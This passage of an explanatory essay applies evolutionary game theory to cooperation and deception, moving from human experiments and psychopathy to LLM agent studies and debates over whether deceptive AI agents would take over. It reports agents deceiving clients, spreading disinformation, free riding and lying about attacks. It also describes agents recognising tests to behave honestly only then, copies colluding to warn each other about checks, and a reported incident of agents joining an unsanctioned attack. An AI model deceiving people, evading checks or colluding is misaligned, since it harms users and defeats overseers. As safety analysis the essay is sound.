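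Even exactly equal earnings would not show that the mixture was stable, and Houser and Kurzban's results give little sign that any type does better when it is rare. In their fitted relationship, replacing a free rider with a conditional cooperator adds 21 tokens to the group's total, of which the conditional cooperator receives 10.5. Conditional cooperators contribute about 17 tokens more than free riders on average, so the conditional cooperator would earn 6.6 tokens less than the free rider would have. Because the fitted relationship is linear, this loss is the same whatever the mix of types. A better test would compare what free riders and cooperators earn in groups with very different mixes of types.

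The types were also not entirely fixed. During the first seven games, free riders contributed about 0.2 tokens more for each additional token that others contributed on average. In later games, this figure rose to more than 0.8, so they responded much more like conditional cooperators. In 2012, Stefan Volk and his colleagues measured people's types three times over five months and found that the overall share of each type was more stable than individuals' types, so shares can stay steady while people switch between types.

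A person's apparent type can also depend on the task. *Conditional cooperation Type stability across games* (2023) classifies people by how they respond in a two-player game where each player either sends money or keeps it. This game has no middling amount, so someone who contributes most when others contribute a middling amount would have to appear as a different type.

Natural selection could maintain the types only if the differences between them were partly heritable and affected how many children people had. The Economist's *Games people play* (2005), a report on the experiment, noted that equal success in a laboratory game is very different from equal success in reproduction. A student who earns a few cents more by free riding in a laboratory does not have more children as a result, but the same behaviour in everyday life might lose them friends or a job.

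The laboratory game is also a poor model of what could have maintained a mixture of types during human evolution, because its benefits are linear. With linear benefits, a mixture can't be stable in random groups without reputations or punishment. If human types are at an equilibrium, some other kind of interaction must maintain it. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people may have evolved to cooperate in situations with nonlinear benefits, where cooperating was more advantageous when fewer others did it.

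People may cooperate in the laboratory because human psychology evolved in small groups, where nearly everyone would meet again. Critics respond that people do adjust to their situation, and cooperate less when nobody is watching or when a relationship is about to end. Whichever view is right, the way people treat strangers in a single game is not necessarily what natural selection would favour in such games.

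Computer simulations show that a mixture of human types is possible in theory. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, simulated groups under conditions meant to resemble human life before farming. Selfish agents, cooperators who never punished and reciprocators who did could all persist at substantial frequencies. But Kurzban and Houser's game did not include punishment, so their reciprocators are not the same type as those in the simulation. Similar shares of each type in the game and the simulation would therefore not confirm the model.

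### Psychopathy as a rare form of cheating

In 1995, Linda Mealey made the best-known case that a minority of people inherit a tendency to cheat. She was writing about sociopathy, her term for the pattern of manipulation and lack of guilt that many researchers call psychopathy. She estimated that it affected about 3–4% of men and less than 1% of women. Psychopaths would therefore account for only a small part of the free riding in public-goods games. Even if 4% of players were psychopaths and all of them free rode, they would make up about one in seven of the free riders that Fischbacher and colleagues found.

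Mealey distinguished primary from secondary sociopaths. She argued that primary sociopaths inherit a temperament with little fear, shame or guilt. When they are rare, they meet many trusting partners to exploit. As they become more common, others grow more suspicious and harder to exploit. This negative frequency dependence would keep primary sociopaths at a low, stable share in every society. Secondary sociopaths cheat in response to poverty, poor parenting or other disadvantages, so their share should vary with circumstances.

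Psychopaths may not be a separate type, however. In 2006, John Edens and his colleagues analysed psychopathy scores among offenders and found that the trait varied by degree, with no clear boundary between psychopaths and others. An earlier study by Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey had found evidence of such a boundary. If the trait is continuous, the share of psychopaths depends on where researchers draw the line. Frequency dependence could still act on a continuous trait, but it might not preserve two distinct types.

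Psychopathy could also persist because mutation keeps producing it. Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller argued in 2006 that recurring mutations explain common inherited mental disorders better than selection that maintains variation, although it is less clear that their argument applies to psychopathy. Twin studies have found that genes contribute substantially to psychopathic traits, which doesn't favor either explanation because both predict it.

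Mealey's account also predicts that primary sociopaths will leave more surviving children than other people where they are unusually rare, and fewer where they are unusually common. To test this, researchers would need to compare the two groups' numbers of surviving children across populations with different shares of primary sociopaths, and to separate the effects of inherited temperament from those of poverty and upbringing.

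## Experiments with competing and adapting AI agents

Most current AI agents are programs that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose their actions. To find out whether deceptive agents would coexist with honest ones or replace them, an experiment needs agents that behave differently (variation), a rule that makes successful agents more common (copying by success), and a test of whether each type increases when it is rare. Most of the experiments described here lack at least one of these.

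They also mostly used models released in 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Agents that write programs for each other to read

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) came close to meeting all three requirements. They gave the model Kimi-K2 three sets of instructions. Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or harming their opponents, deceptive agents could mislead their opponents whenever it helped, and payoff-maximizers tried to score as highly as possible. Each agent wrote a program to play on its behalf, and each program could read its opponent's code.

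Pairs of agents played ten matches and could rewrite their programs after each one. Some pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with ten rounds per match. Others played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not score much more than their opponents.

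The researchers then used the average scores to calculate how the shares of the three types would change under replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizers took over regardless of the starting mix. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and the other with only deceptive agents, so neither game produced a stable mixture.

A simple example shows how repeated play can produce two stable outcomes. In each round of this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose some programs play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, while others always defect. Their scores over ten rounds are:

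| Program | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Neither tit for tat nor "always defect" can invade when rare, because each does better against itself than the other does against it. Tit for tat takes over if it starts above one-seventeenth (about 6%) of the population and dies out if it starts below that. The deceptive agents wrote more complicated programs than "always defect", but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that programs resembling tit for tat explain why cooperative agents did well.

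The agents in the experiment varied, and the calculation then had more successful agents copied more often and implicitly tested whether a rare type could spread. However, the researchers did not run a live population in which successful agents multiplied. Each agent had ten matches to adapt to a single opponent, and its average score might be different if it kept meeting new ones.

The stable outcomes also apply only to the three types in the calculation. A program that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would score 32 against tit for tat, which scores only 30 against itself. It could invade a population of tit-for-tat players unless those players read its code and responded. The agents' programs relied on reading code most heavily in the first match and much less afterwards.

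### Populations that copy successful agents

Other researchers have designed experiments in which new agents learn from successful ones. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donor game, in which a player can give up resources to benefit another. The more successful half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies with advice from the survivors. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation increased over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5.

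These changes may not be due to selection. If a model tends to write strategies that are slightly more generous than the ones they replace, cooperation will rise even if the researchers pick the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out this bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore added a neutral condition without selection, so that any difference between conditions would show the effect of selection. Its agents also did not know the rules of the market, so they could not plan how to survive.

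*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who each chose a model and a general attitude for their AI assistant. The assistants played games in groups of 4 or 64, and less successful users tended to imitate more successful ones. The population fluctuated around a particular mix of models and attitudes rather than settling on a single type.

Either stable coexistence or mutation could explain this. In each generation, a user's model had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so did their attitude. If 0.25% of cooperative assistants became selfish in each generation, and selfish assistants were copied 5% less often, mutation alone would keep about 5% of the population selfish.

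*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) put LLM agents into evolutionary tournaments with well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One tournament began with two copies of each of 12 strategies, including agents based on OpenAI and Gemini models. After one phase, a strategy that never forgives a defection had gained a copy, and a strategy that plays at random had lost one. The tournament therefore had a variety of strategies and copied the more successful ones. Each strategy began at only 8% of the population, but it faced a mixture of 11 others, so an increase would not show that it could invade a population made up entirely of one rival strategy.

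The tournaments also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, from 10% to 75%, which can determine whether cooperation is stable. With the payoffs from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's game, a 10% chance gives matches of ten rounds on average, and tit for tat can resist defectors. With a 75% chance, matches average 1.3 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players then average 4 points each, while a defector averages about 5.3 against tit for tat, so defectors can invade a tit-for-tat population.

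Calculations like these show which strategies selection would favour, but LLM agents may behave differently before any selection occurs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculated how strategies would evolve as a game's payoffs grew. In all 80 versions of the calculation, the share of players who always defected rose, and it exceeded 90% when the payoffs were large enough. The combined data from real LLM agents showed the opposite trend, mainly because of the GPT and Grok models, although individual models differed.

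### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolving Deception* that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when agents compete and adapt. In their experiment, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile giving its true abilities, prices and deadlines, but the client saw only what the bidders told it. An auditor compared their statements with the profiles. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

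In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for no more than $5,000, and neither of the two bidders can honestly promise to meet both terms. One can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

After a five-round session, one of the bidders reviewed the rounds and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

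| Model | Win rate before and after | Sessions with any deception | Turns with any deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

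Every model deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before revising its instructions, and did so more often afterward. Deception therefore did not emerge through adaptation.

The increase in win rates is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match an earlier test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, GPT-5 won 6% of contests as the first bidder and 4% as the second, although the client was supposed to choose one bidder each time. Ying and colleagues do not explain the missing wins. If the client always picks a winner, two evenly matched bidders should each win half the time, so GPT-5's 48% would not show an advantage over its opponent.

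More deception did not always lead to more wins. In debates between Kimi and Qwen where neither agent revised its instructions, Kimi won 80% of contests and used deception in 36% of its turns when the instructions did not mention deception. When the instructions allowed deception, Kimi won 66% of contests and used deception in 62% of its turns. However, Qwen's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of Kimi's deception.

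Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty and others towards deception. In this smaller test of three models and ten scenarios, honesty-guided agents also won often, and Gemini won every contest. But about 40% of the honesty-guided agents' turns still contained deception. With honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents without it, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. These wins therefore do not show that honest bidders can compete.

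The strongest evidence that deception gives an advantage comes from a test that applied strategies developed in one scenario to nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every new contest after deception-guided revision of their instructions. Qwen won only 67% after honesty-guided revision, and agents with unrevised instructions won between 11% and 22%.

None of these tests shows that deception is evolutionarily stable. The agents in the experiment varied, but none copied a more successful one, and each revised its instructions only once. A test of evolutionary stability would place a few honest bidders in a population of deceptive ones and measure whether the honest bidders won more contracts. The client would also need to learn from whether winners kept their promises. In this experiment it never found out, so it could not become more suspicious as deception spread.

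El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar link between competitive success and deception by optimizing models to win over simulated audiences:

| Setting | Gain in success | Increase in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

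Deception and disinformation increased even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. The reported increases are relative, so they do not give the share of messages that were deceptive. An increase of 188.6% could raise the share of posts containing disinformation from 1% to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%. The figures also do not show whether deceptive agents would replace honest ones, because they measure only how optimization changed the models' behaviour.

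### Free riding and punishment

Researchers have also given AI agents the public-goods games that economists use to study people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven agents at a time over 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters increased each group's total contributions by 60% and divided the result equally among its members.

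Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
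| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The first four models in the table are not reasoning models, and none of them free rode. People in the original version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's 18.7. Free riding among the reasoning models ranged from 0% to 69%, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. The results for o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini are less reliable because each comes from a single run.

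Agents based on o1-mini often justified free riding as the way to maximize their own payoff. They contributed less as the game went on, and their groups earned less than groups of GPT-4o agents. But as in the human games, a free rider in a mixed group would earn more than the contributors before any rewards or punishments.

The experiment compared models separately and did not increase the share of successful agents over time. It therefore shows which models tended to free ride, but not whether a rare free rider would spread among cooperative agents or a rare cooperator would spread among free riders.

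It also does not show how much sanctions helped, because agents chose whether to use them. Models already inclined to cooperate may have preferred groups with sanctions. All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, Teo compared games with and without punishment. The agents played in groups of four for ten rounds, using versions of the model Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In comparable human experiments, punishment raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the AI agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

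Poor targeting may be part of the reason. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Agents running the largest model tended to punish low contributors, but their contributions still fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded any unreadable punishment decision as zero, so the agents may have chosen more punishment than the data show.

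The agents' contributions also did not decline as people's usually do. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the agents' average contribution rose slightly for every model size. When Teo told agents what others would contribute, those using the largest model adjusted their contributions about as much as human conditional cooperators do. But they did not seem to do the same from round to round during a game. The experiments did not have agents copy more successful agents or test whether one strategy could invade another, and they used only a single family of fairly small models.

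### Lying about planned attacks

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 agents, all using gpt-5-mini, managed industry and military forces while sharing a limited natural environment. They could attack their neighbours, but everyone lost if the environment ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage.

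In some versions of the game, agents announced whom they planned to attack next. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent did something else. Agents lied even without permission to lie, and permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal. This measure cannot distinguish a lie from a change of plan, such as when an agent intends to attack a neighbour but decides against it because the neighbour builds up its forces.

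Announcements reduced the share of games that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%. However, attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

In the games with announcements, allowing lies raised survival from 26% to 40% when agents had no record of their neighbours' honesty, and from 32% to 47% when they did. More of the environment also remained at the end. Permission to lie may have changed agents' behaviour in other ways, so the lies themselves may not have caused the improvement.

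Bhandary and colleagues use "coexistence" for games in which several agents survive to the final turn, not for a stable mixture of honest and deceptive types. The agents differed in their resources and neighbours but not in any inherited tendency to lie, and survivors did not reproduce. A game could therefore end in "coexistence" whether all of the survivors lied or none of them did.

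## Would deceptive AI agents remain a minority or take over?

The laboratory experiments do not show what would happen if AI agents competed for customers over many generations, so predictions rest mainly on theory. Some researchers expect competition to favour agents that deceive people, while others expect developers and customers to eliminate them. Deceptive agents could also persist without taking over, as cheaters do in many yeast cultures.

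### The argument for takeover

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, because companies will adapt agents to different tasks, build new agents from old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. He also expects competition to push companies to give agents more freedom and less oversight.

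Deceptive agents would do well partly because they have more options. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law, and another instructs its agents only to avoid being caught breaking it. The second company's agents can obey the law when that works best and break it when they can do so undetected. Deceptive agents may also last longer, because people will shut down agents that seem dangerous, and deceptive agents can appear safe. Hendrycks therefore expects the ability to deceive to become more common even if few agents have it at first.

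He doubts that the forces behind cooperation in nature would protect people. Reciprocity would give AI agents little reason to help humans who had nothing to offer in return, although agents might still cooperate with one another. Selection for helping relatives would lead AI agents to favour other AI agents over humans.

Hendrycks's conclusion covers much more than deception. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to, so an agent that takes someone's job can be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. Such agents could take over while remaining honest.

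Hendrycks also acknowledges that stable populations in nature often include some deceivers. He adds that punishment has never eliminated human aggression and deception, because some people behave well only when they might get caught. If AI agents resembled those people, every agent might be capable of deception but use it only occasionally.

### Do people breed AI agents?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have produced many docile and obedient dogs by controlling which ones reproduce. People similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to reject systems that show signs of deceit, which would put those systems at a disadvantage.

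They agree that a selfish agent might hide its aims from developers. But they object that this assumes the agent is already selfish, when natural selection was supposed to explain how it became selfish. They argue that natural selection could be responsible only if deception built up over many generations without developers responding effectively.

This objection is stronger against the claim that selection creates deception than against the claim that selection spreads it. Agents could first become deceptive for another reason, such as imitating human behaviour in their training data. In the bidding experiment with self-revising agents, every model deceived clients before revising its instructions.

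Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, take the danger more seriously in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point out that anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published its parameters. A developer might select for docility while other people select for the ability to hold users' attention or evade filters.

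Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and that their different preferences make it less likely that one selfish type will prevail. Dog owners, for example, have bred dogs for many purposes. But whether deception spreads depends more on what the people choosing agents can see than on what we call the process. A customer who chooses the agent with the most impressive report may unknowingly select for exaggeration.

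Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge only how the systems behave, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that deceives once in 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 jobs without deceiving anyone.

Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though not yet as a result of evolution. They also warn that imperfect attempts to contain evolving systems would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. Deceptive agents could survive such an arms race indefinitely, but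 their share might rise and fall considerably.

### The argument for a persistent minority

The argument that deceptive agents will persist as a minority has three premises:

- Deception pays less as it spreads.
- Honest agents have an advantage when they are rare.
- People or programs copy successful agents from a varied stock.

Together these premises can prevent deceptive agents from taking over, but they don't guarantee that deceivers will persist or be a minority.

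Deceptive agents gain less as deception spreads only if their targets respond to it. For example, customers who have been deceived might check more work or avoid unfamiliar agents. Clients in the bidding experiment could not respond, because they never learned whether the winner had told the truth.

Deception can become more advantageous as it spreads if enforcement has a fixed capacity. Suppose inspectors can catch 50 deceivers a month, and deceiving is worthwhile whenever the monthly risk of detection is below 20%. Deception then spreads if there are more than 250 deceivers at the start and declines if there are fewer. With 1,000 deceivers, for example, each faces a 5% risk, compared with 50% if there are only 100.

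The second premise requires customers to recognize at least some honest agents. Otherwise, a rare honest agent faces the same distrust as the deceivers. A good reputation lets an honest agent keep some of the trust it creates, much as yeast that make invertase keep some of the sugar the enzyme produces. This advantage weakens if deceivers can earn the same reputation, for example by behaving honestly on small jobs and deceiving customers on large ones.

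The third premise is only partly true today. Hendrycks is probably right that companies will want different agents for different purposes, and customers tend to adopt products that have worked for others. But a popular agent doesn't necessarily pass on its behaviour, since its developer may build the next version from a different model. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a reproducible way to measure whether an AI deployment has become capable of evolving.

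Existing systems show why this needs measuring. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a new version, then tests it. It has variation, inheritance and selection, but Boudry points out that people choose the coding tests that determine success. In Tierra, by contrast, simple programs copy themselves and compete for computer memory and processing time. Boudry writes that such systems have produced parasites, deception and frequency-dependent selection. Cheating can therefore evolve among programs without anyone selecting for it, but these programs are much simpler than AI agents.

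AI developers can also copy ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this tangles lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this copying to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, which lets resistance spread faster. The comparison with bacteria seems more apt for deception, because a successful deceptive tactic can spread by imitation among agents with no common ancestor.

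### An inspection game

Adding unreliable checks to the earlier game between sellers and buyers shows when checking would keep deceivers rare. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose buyers can check an agent's work at a cost *k*. A check catches deception with probability *d*, and catching it saves the buyer *D*. Compared with an honest agent, a deceiver gains *g* if the buyer misses the deception and loses *L* if the buyer catches it.

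Let *p* be the share of agents that deceive and *q* the share of jobs that buyers check. A check saves the buyer *pdD* on average, so checking pays if *pdD* > *k*. A deceiver's average gain over an honest agent is

*g*(1 − *qd*) − *Lqd*.

Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when

*p*\* = *k*/(*dD*)

*q*\* = *g*/[*d*(*g* + *L*)].

With *k* = 1, *D* = 20, *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, deceivers make up 6.25% of agents and buyers check 25% of jobs. The table shows what happens as checks become less reliable.

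| Chance that a check catches deception | Deceivers | Jobs that buyers check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 100% | 0% |

When *d* falls from 80% to 40%, the deceivers' share doubles but they remain a small minority. If *d* falls below *g*/(*g* + *L*), which is 20% here, deception pays even when buyers check every job, and the deceivers' share jumps from about 25% to 100%. Deceivers also take over if *dD* is less than *k* (here, when *d* is below 5%), because checking then never pays. So if agents are becoming harder to check, a small minority of deceivers now is weak evidence that they will stay a minority.

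Deceivers can also be a stable majority. If the buyer loses only 2 instead of 20 from each deception, 80% reliable checks leave 62.5% of agents deceptive. Buyers have little reason to look for deception that does them little harm, so minor exaggeration could be common in a market where serious fraud is rare.

As in the earlier game, a heavier penalty reduces checking but not the deceivers' share. Raising *L* from 4 to 9 halves the checking rate to 12.5% and leaves deceivers at 6.25%. The same increase can still help prevent a takeover, because checks then need to be only 10% reliable to prevent one, rather than 20%.

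The shares again circle the equilibrium without settling. The deceivers' share averages 6.25% over a full cycle but could be much higher at its peak.

### How AI agents differ from organisms

The inspection game assumes a large population of agents, each of which either deceives or does not. But millions of AI agents may be copies of a few models. Suppose five models handle 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all jobs, and each model either always deceives or never does. The deceivers' share of jobs could be 5% or 10%, but it could not settle at 6.25%. An update that made the largest model deceptive would immediately raise that share by 40 percentage points.

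Running many copies of a model also makes its deception easier to discover. If the model deceives on 1% of jobs, buyers check 25% of jobs and a check catches 80% of deception, one job in 500 exposes the model on average. The chance of at least one exposure in 1,000 jobs across all copies is about 86%. If buyers share what they find, the developer can correct every copy at once, whereas honeybees have to find and eat worker-laid eggs one at a time.

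#### One model can do both

A single model can also deceive in some situations and be honest in others, a conditional tactic like that of an animal that fights when large and sneaks when small. With the original payoffs (*g* = 1 and *L* = 4), deception gains more than it loses on average when the buyer has less than a 20% chance of catching it. A model that always judged this chance correctly would never do worse on average than an honest model, so it could replace the honest one. If only 5% of jobs were safe enough to deceive on, 5% of acts would be deceptive even though every agent was willing to deceive.

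Hendrycks's argument about extra options could therefore be right about agents even if deceptive acts remained rare. But it depends on how well agents judge the risk of detection. An agent that deceives when the true chance of detection is 60% loses 2 on average.

Agents may also recognize when someone is testing them. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during tests. Suppose buyers test each agent before hiring it, and the test catches 80% of the deceivers that don't recognize it. If deceivers recognize the test 80% of the time, and behave honestly when they do, it catches only 16% of them. That is below the 20% needed to prevent a takeover in the example. Unannounced checks of real work are harder to evade, because an agent that suspects a check has to do that job honestly.

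#### Developers can retrain agents

Boudry argues that deception currently puts AI models at a disadvantage, because developers respond by retraining them. He also cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Developers may be making models more honest, or the models may be getting better at recognizing tests.

Retraining can let deceptive and honest agents coexist even if deception gives the same advantage no matter how common it is. Suppose deceptive agents spread 5% faster than honest ones each month, and developers retrain 4% of the deceptive agents to be honest each month. Deceptive agents then settle at about 20% of all agents. If developers retrain only 1% a month, deceptive agents settle at about 80%, and if they retrain more than 5%, deceptive agents disappear.

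This calculation fits a market with many modified versions of each model better than one in which developers can update every copy at once. It also assumes that retraining makes agents honest. Suppose a model deceives on 5% of jobs, and developers can detect 80% of those cases. If retraining removes only the deception they detect, the model will still deceive on 1% of jobs, and the same checks won't detect it.

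#### Copies can act together

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent decided not to take part, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

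The 700 agents were a majority, but we can't infer an evolutionary equilibrium from that share, because the incident did not involve successful agents leaving more copies over many generations. It does show that many agents can join in the same misbehaviour within days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigators of AI misbehaviour to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether copies of a model colluded. If training rewarded the behaviour, later models might inherit it.

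Cooperation between deceivers could make the inspection game unstable. Suppose deceivers warn one another about checks, so that the chance of catching one falls from 80% when deceivers are very rare to 40% when they are half of all agents, and towards zero as they approach 100%. The game still has a balance point at about 6.7% deceivers. But because checks become less effective as deceivers spread, each swing in the share of deceivers is larger than the last under replicator dynamics. Eventually checking is no longer worthwhile for buyers, and deceivers take over. If buyers shared reports and became better at catching deceivers as deception spread, the swings would shrink instead.

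Honest agents could also work together to police deceptive ones. Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of cooperative agents that would restrain selfish ones, and Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down dangerous ones. Hendrycks warns that such policing would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, or if the agents colluded against people.

### When buyers stop trusting agents

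Trust can be a public good in a market for AI agents. Honest agents create it by doing reliable work, and deceptive agents use it without contributing. If buyers lose trust in all agents, the market could shrink or disappear, much as a bacterial population collapses when too few cells make a shared enzyme.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose an honest agent's work is worth 10 to a buyer and costs the agent's owner 6 to provide, while a deceptive agent's work is worth nothing and costs its owner 1. If buyers know the share of deceivers but cannot identify them, they will pay no more than the average value of the work.

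| Deceivers | Price | Profit from an honest agent | Profit from a deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 40% | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Deceptive agents always earn 5 more than honest ones, so they spread. Once they exceed 40%, owners of honest agents lose money and withdraw. Buyers then have no reason to pay for the work that remains. The market therefore starts to collapse while deceivers are still a minority.

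Buyers can prevent deceptive agents from taking over if they know who made each agent and hold that developer responsible. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which have become safer while competing for passengers. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Air travel continued, and the bankruptcy gave other airlines a reason to protect their passengers.

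A market can also recover from a loss of trust more easily than a bacterial population can recover from extinction. Buyers could hire people instead of agents until checks improved, and then return. But a buyer may never learn that an agent has lied. If deception stayed hidden, buyers would have no reason to pay less or leave, and deceptive agents could take over without the market collapsing.
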